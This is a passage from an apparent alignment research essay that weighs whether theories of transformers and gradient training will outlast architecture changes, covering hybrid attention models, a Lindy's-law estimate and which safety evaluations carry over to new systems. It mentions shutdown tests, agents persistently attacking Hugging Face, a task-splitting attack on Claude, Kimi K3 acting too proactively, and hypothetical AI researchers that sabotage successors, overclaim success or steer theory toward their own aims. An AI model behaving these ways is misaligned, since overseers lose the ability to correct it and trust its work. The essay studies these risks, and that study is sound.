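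A commenter replied that "goal-directed" can mean two things. A system might pursue one fixed goal in every context, or it might be able to competently pursue whatever goals the context sets. The commenter thought that high capability implies only the second and that the first is much more dangerous. Others added that a system could be able to force an outcome and still choose not to.

The researcher considered context-dependent goals unstable. For example, a person who ignores free money every Tuesday will regret it on Wednesday and try to change. The researcher argued that competent research requires some long-term goals, and that a system with such goals has a reason to remove habits that interfere with them, but admitted that the strength of the pressure to remove them was unclear.

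The Tuesday example assumes that the person still wants money on Wednesday. A model that takes a new goal from each prompt has no lasting interest that its earlier behaviour could have harmed. The argument applies more strongly to an AI agent that keeps memories and works on one project for months, because it could notice that a temporary goal had set the project back. Whether it would then change itself or follow its next instruction depends on how developers trained it.

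The two sides make different predictions about more capable models. If the researcher is right, models that can do long, original research will have increasingly stable goals, even if they received little reinforcement learning, and those goals will be harder to change with instructions. If context-dependent goals are enough, models will pursue a goal persistently within a task but still switch goals when the instructions change. In the shutdown tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied once its instructions gave shutdown priority, which fits the second prediction better. The persistence of the agents that attacked Hugging Face fits both predictions, because it occurred within one kind of task.

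### Where agent theory applies

Agent theory can still apply after architectures change, but it applies to a particular model only to the extent that the model behaves as an agent, which can vary between tasks. A utility function that predicts a model's choices between two sentences might not predict what the model does over a week of coding.

Researchers could test whether a model has consistent preferences by estimating its utilities from choices in short tasks, then using them to predict its decisions in long projects with different instructions. If the predictions failed, theorems about utility maximisers would be poor guides to the model's behaviour in those projects, even if the utilities fitted the short-task choices well. If the predictions became more accurate as models became more capable, agent theory would apply to more of the systems that developers build, including ones that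 no longer use attention.

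## How long each level's assumptions may hold, and what research carries over

Theories of transformers, unlike agent theory, assume attention, and developers are changing attention quickly. Technical reports from 2026 show which parts of the 2017 transformer design the leading open models still use.

### How far leading models have moved from the 2017 transformer

When a transformer with full attention processes a prompt, the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. Memory use also grows with length. These computing and memory requirements matter more now that companies want models to work on one task for hours.

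*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 58 releases from 14 model families by how each model uses earlier text. It counts a design as hybrid if it combines different methods, such as full attention in some layers and a recurrent state in others. None of the six releases from 2022 and 2023 was hybrid, compared with 9 of 25 in 2024 and 2025, and 17 of 27 in 2026 up to late September. The researchers picked the families by hand and could classify only models with published designs, so the counts are weak evidence about closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

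Some hybrids are close to the original design. In MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 60 layers let each token attend only to a window of recent tokens, and another ten let it attend to the whole text. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 departs further from that design. According to its model card, 24 of its 93 layers use a form of full attention and the other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention. Despite its name, Kimi Delta Attention keeps a fixed-size state, as Mamba does. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model with such layers, explains how they update their state. For each new token, the layer looks up what its state already holds under that token's key, compares this with the new information and writes only the difference. Older entries fade at different rates.

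Recurrent layers also work at large scale. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model that combines Mamba layers with attention. It has 550 billion weights, over 4,000 times as many as the Mamba model in which researchers traced the induction circuit. NVIDIA chose the design mainly for speed, and reports that the model produces 1.6 to 5.9 times as much output per second as three open models with similar accuracy. However, NVIDIA ran its own model on different software, which may explain some of the difference.

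The trend is mixed. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, moved from a hybrid to full attention, and then to a mixture of full attention and sparse attention, which limits each token to selected parts of the text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model that uses full attention throughout and, by its developers' account, ranked first or second among open models on most agentic and coding tests at release. Of the eleven strong open models that Tan and colleagues compared in September 2026, five have recurrent layers, but all eleven can look up specific parts of the earlier text directly.

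Developers are changing the residual stream too. In an ordinary transformer, a layer F updates the stream x as follows:

x_next = x + F(x)

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces this with

X_next = B X + C F(A X)

Here X holds several parallel streams. A blends them into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the streams with one another. A researcher looking for a feature in this model has to search several streams, and B may have spread the feature across them since an earlier layer wrote it. In Kimi K3, layers retrieve selected results from earlier layers instead of using a running total that weights them all equally.

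*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also changes how tokens pass through the stack. It splits 40 layers into an encoder and a decoder of 20 layers each, and most prompt tokens skip much of the decoder's computation. When a decoder layer attends to distant text, it has access only to the encoder's output. A long-range induction head in the decoder could therefore use a record of the previous token only if the encoder had made it, whereas in an ordinary transformer any earlier layer could have made it.

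DeepSeek still calls both models transformers. This is reasonable because they derive from the 2017 design, but a researcher can't infer from the name that a theory of that design still applies.

### What has happened to gradient training

None of these changes replaces gradient training. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens and NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion, and both then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers also train mixture-of-experts models with gradients. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts and about 4% of its weights for each token, but gradient training sets all of its weights.

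The details of the update rule have changed. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 use an optimiser called Muon, which starts from the gradient but adjusts each matrix of weight changes as a whole before applying it. A theory that assumes only repeated steps toward lower loss still covers Muon, but an inductive bias measured with one optimiser might differ with another.

DeepSeek and NVIDIA have also added a stage at the end of training. They first train specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding (more than ten in NVIDIA's case), then train the final model to match the specialists' predictions on text it writes itself. This is still gradient training, but the final model now learns partly from other models. Most experiments on emergent misalignment used written examples, so it is unclear whether bad behaviour in one specialist would spread through the final model in the same way.

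### Estimating survival from an idea's age

Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that the longer an idea has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. Alexander applies it to AI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). Transformers are nine years old, and deep learning is 16, counting from 2010. He therefore expects something as revolutionary as the transformer in about nine years and as revolutionary as deep learning in about 16. He gives the first a 25% chance of arriving within three years, and the second a 25% chance of arriving within five.

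These figures roughly fit a formula in which an idea of age a lasts at least t more years with probability

a / (a + t)

The formula follows if today is a random moment in the idea's life. A nine-year-old idea will last five more years if its whole life is at least 14 years, which means at most 9/14 of that life has passed. A random moment falls within the first 9/14 with probability 9/14, or 64%.

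| Years from now | Transformers (from 2017) | Deep learning (from 2010) | Gradient-trained networks (from 1986) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 84% | 93% |
| 5 | 64% | 76% | 89% |
| 10 | 47% | 62% | 80% |
| 20 | 31% | 44% | 67% |

Suppose a theory is useless once its subject disappears. Under these probabilities, a theory of transformers must be 0.762 / 0.643, or about 1.19, times as useful as a theory of deep learning while both apply to have the same expected value five years from now. The required ratio rises to 1.30 at ten years and 1.43 at 20, but it never exceeds 16/9, or about 1.78.

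On these numbers, a modest gain in predictive power justifies the narrower assumption, because the broader theory has an advantage only if transformers disappear and deep learning survives, which has a 12% probability over five years. A theory of transformers would need to be 1.19 times as useful as the broader theory to break even. Nobody can check whether existing theories meet that threshold, because there is no common scale for measuring a theory's usefulness to alignment.

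### Problems with the estimate

The results depend heavily on the starting date. The last column of the table counts from 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's gradient. That date gives gradient-trained networks an 89% chance of lasting five more years. The break-even figure is 1.38, and its limit is 40/9, or 4.4. For singular learning theory and simplicity bias, 1986 is a better starting date than 2010, since neither depends on what changed around 2010. But a defender of narrower theories can also choose an earlier date. Researchers were using attention in 2014, so a theory that needs only attention would have a 71% chance instead of 64%.

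A theory can also remain partly useful when the architecture changes. Three quarters of Kimi K3's layers no longer use full attention, but the rest could contain ordinary induction heads. If a theory of transformers kept half its value after another kind of deep learning replaced them, it would need to be only 1.08 times as useful to break even over five years. A theory can also fail while its architecture survives. A transformer that fed its hidden state back into itself would still have attention, but its opaque serial depth could be so large that it no longer had to reason in words.

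AI research may also speed up. Alexander expects new ideas to arrive faster than Lindy's law implies, because the field has grown and AI systems will increasingly contribute. For example, Kimi (2026) reports that late in Kimi K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's arithmetic on chips. If research became twice as fast, the next five years would count as ten at the old pace. Transformers would then have a 47% chance of surviving those five years, and deep learning a 62% chance. Both theories would lose value, but the break-even figure would rise only from 1.19 to 1.30.

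However, faster change would leave less time to adapt. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, and Alexander attributes most of that time to scaling up. Companies now have the computing power to train a promising new design at full scale almost immediately, so alignment researchers might get little chance to study small versions first.

Alexander also argues that companies risk adopting a new paradigm only when the old one stops improving with scale. If he is right, forecasters should watch the returns to scaling rather than the paradigm's age. The reports from 2026 complicate this, since developers have made large changes to attention without waiting for progress to stop. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that changes to architecture, training and data together made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as in the previous model, a gain large enough to be worth pursuing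 even while the old design still improves.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with Tsvi, Abram Demski notes that companies had changed their approach twice in four years, by adding training on human preferences in 2022 and reinforcement learning on checkable problems in 2024. Each change removed a limit. A model trained only to predict human text can learn little beyond what people write, whereas preference training can use people's ability to recognise answers better than they could write themselves. Training on checkable problems doesn't require people to judge each answer.

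Both changes kept transformers and gradient descent but altered what training rewards. The theory of belief states and the persona account of emergent misalignment both depend on models being trained to predict, so the 89% figure for gradient-trained networks does not apply to either.

Lindy's law is even less useful for agent theory, where the uncertainty is about whether AI systems will fit the mathematics. Expected utility theory dates from the 1940s, so the formula gives it about a 94% chance of lasting five more years, but hardly anyone doubts that the mathematics will survive. Recent training may make AI systems fit it better. Kimi trained K3 for long, difficult tasks and warns that it can be too proactive, making unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. This behavior makes it more useful to describe K3 in terms of goals, but K3 could behave this way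 without stable preferences.

### Reusing evaluations and tools on different systems

Research on today's models might still help after its theoretical assumptions fail. In a forum post, one alignment researcher considered what research would still be useful if the first AI capable of taking over were quite different from a language model. The researcher defined language models as systems trained by gradient descent on large amounts of data, then by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The alternatives included systems that learn mainly by updating a memory bank, systems that rely heavily on hand-built symbolic reasoning, and systems that learn to act before they learn much about the world.

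Behavioural evaluations would transfer most directly. A test of whether a system can break into a computer, or will deceive its overseers, needs only inputs and outputs. The software that runs the tests and searches the results could stay much the same.

Many experiments could transfer as well, because researchers could ask the same questions about a new kind of system and test them in the same way. For example, they could reward the system for cheating on tasks and see whether broader misbehaviour follows, as they did with language models, perhaps using the same tasks. They could also repeat exercises in which one team trains a hidden objective into a model and another team tries to find it.

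The researcher expected interpretability tools to transfer to a fair extent, because no system needs all its knowledge for any one task, so a method that finds the few active components should work on many designs. The results from Mamba support this for sparse autoencoders, but Mamba is a much easier case than a system built around symbolic reasoning, because it is still a gradient-trained network that learns from text.

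Research on chains of thought would transfer worst, since a new system might not write any. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) raises the same concern and adds that current interpretability techniques might not apply to other architectures.

A deeper problem is that a different system might generalise differently. Suppose a questionnaire reliably identifies language models that flatter their users. Developers could easily give the same questionnaire to a new kind of AI, but the AI's answers might not predict whether it flatters anyone. Similarly, misbehaviour that researchers deliberately train into a new system might not resemble misbehaviour that arises by accident.

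Theories of inductive bias address this problem, so reusing evaluations depends partly on theory at the middle level. The evidence so far is limited but encouraging. Emergent misalignment appeared in a model with both attention and recurrent layers, which suggests that this kind of generalisation still occurs after a moderate change of architecture. To learn whether it also occurs after a larger change, researchers would have to compare test results with later behaviour in each new kind of system.

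An AI product may also change without any change in the models inside it. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* gives the example of attackers who divided a cyber-espionage campaign into small, innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's model Claude and told it that it was working for a legitimate security firm. Each request could look acceptable to a well-aligned model that didn't know the overall purpose. A theory of single networks could be correct about every model in such a system and still fail to predict what the system does. One possible safeguard is that the tasks need a coordinator. If that coordinator is a model, it probably needs enough context to recognise the overall purpose, so its alignment matters again.

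### Aligned models that build their successors

Alignment research on language models could also help indirectly, because language models will probably take part in building whatever replaces them. A misaligned model might sabotage work on its successor's alignment or pass its own goals on to the successor. An aligned model could help design the successor's training, run experiments and monitor the new system for dangerous behaviour.

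According to the forum post, though, a model that doesn't scheme may still do poor alignment research, for example by claiming success too confidently on problems where people can't easily check the answer. Developers would need models that make a real effort on such problems and report honestly when they fail. Research on honesty in language models could therefore be valuable even if their successors share none of their architecture.

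This indirect route requires only that theories of present models hold long enough for people to build trustworthy assistants, even if none of those theories remains true of the successor. It favours narrow theories more than the Lindy calculation does, because that calculation assigns a theory no value after its subject disappears. But companies could use the same assistants to build more capable AI faster, which might cancel the benefit. The post also leaves open whether other kinds of work would help more, and its writer, who was planning to work on language models, had a personal interest in the answer.

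### What to work on if time is short

Short timelines (forecasts that extremely capable AI will arrive within a few years) seem to favour work on present systems, because there is less time for a paradigm shift and a theory that needs decades of development won't be ready. The table's figures support this, since transformers have a 75% chance of lasting three more years and the break-even figure against deep learning is only 1.12. Christiano made a similar argument in 2016, noting that AI built soon would probably use existing methods.

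General theories look better with longer timelines. Over 20 years, a theory of transformers would have to be 2.1 times as useful as a theory of gradient-trained networks to justify choosing it, if gradient-trained networks are dated from 1986. Tsvi thinks that people working to reduce existential risk put too much effort into plans that help only if artificial general intelligence arrives within ten years. Tsvi argues that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, and that humans have few of the ideas evolution found through an enormous search. Tsvi also points out that language models need far more data than people do and did poorly on truly novel tasks.

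Demski replied that researchers had trained modified transformers to about the level of GPT-2 on roughly as much text as a person learns from. Transformers' need for so much data may therefore be fixable without a new paradigm. The two were discussing older models, so their examples of failure on novel tasks are a poor guide to current models.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* disputes the idea that short timelines favor work on present systems. AI systems may soon do much of the alignment research, and people will be able to direct them better in areas that people already partly understand. An unfinished theory could then serve as instructions. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. The argument applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, because interpretability and methods for controlling AI are more likely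 to be useful soon without AI systems' help.

If this is right, researchers should also change how they divide the work. One commenter suggested postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering much easier. Kimi claims that K3 took about two hours to reproduce a set of astrophysics results that would have taken an experienced researcher one or two weeks. That supports the advice, but reproducing known results is quite different from finishing a theory of agents, because nobody knows what the right theory looks like.

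Another commenter thought that short timelines still make long-term theory about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from work on existing systems or policy. The factor of ten is a guess, but if it is even roughly right, it matters far more than a break-even figure of 1.19. The same commenter suspected motivated reasoning, because the argument lets theorists continue their existing work.

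The commenter's most serious objection was that a flawed theory could misdirect the AI researchers and entrench bad ideas. For example, if capable AI researchers had existed in 2022 and been asked to extend the power-seeking theorems, they might have produced hundreds of valid proofs about how many goals give an agent reason to stay on, without asking whether such counts even roughly reflect how training produces goals. Turner came to reject this use of the theorems two years later, but a large group of AI researchers could do years' worth of work on a mistaken premise before anyone reconsidered it.

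Software can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether its assumptions describe the systems that companies build. A safer starting point for AI researchers would therefore include the assumptions, the evidence for each one and an experiment that could refute them. For the power-seeking theorems, researchers could have trained many networks on the same rewards and observed which goals they acted on in new situations. People can prepare this material now, and it would also help human researchers if AI researchers arrived later than expected.

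Independent theorists may also lack access to the strongest models. One participant in the discussion expected several companies to keep selling models nearly as good as their best, which theorists could use without permission from a company's leaders. Others replied that companies may keep the strongest models for themselves, or sell them only to large customers, once the models become very useful for cyberattacks or research. If progress is fast enough, being 90 days behind could mean using a far weaker model. Independent theorists would then have to persuade companies to run their projects, and companies may prefer research that improves their next product.

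The plan also needs AI systems that people can trust to do the research. A misaligned system could complete an agent theory in a way that looked convincing but served its own aims, and its overseers might not understand the subject well enough to notice. Handing over unfinished theory is therefore a poor substitute for alignment research on present models, because it works only if that research has already made the AI systems reliable.
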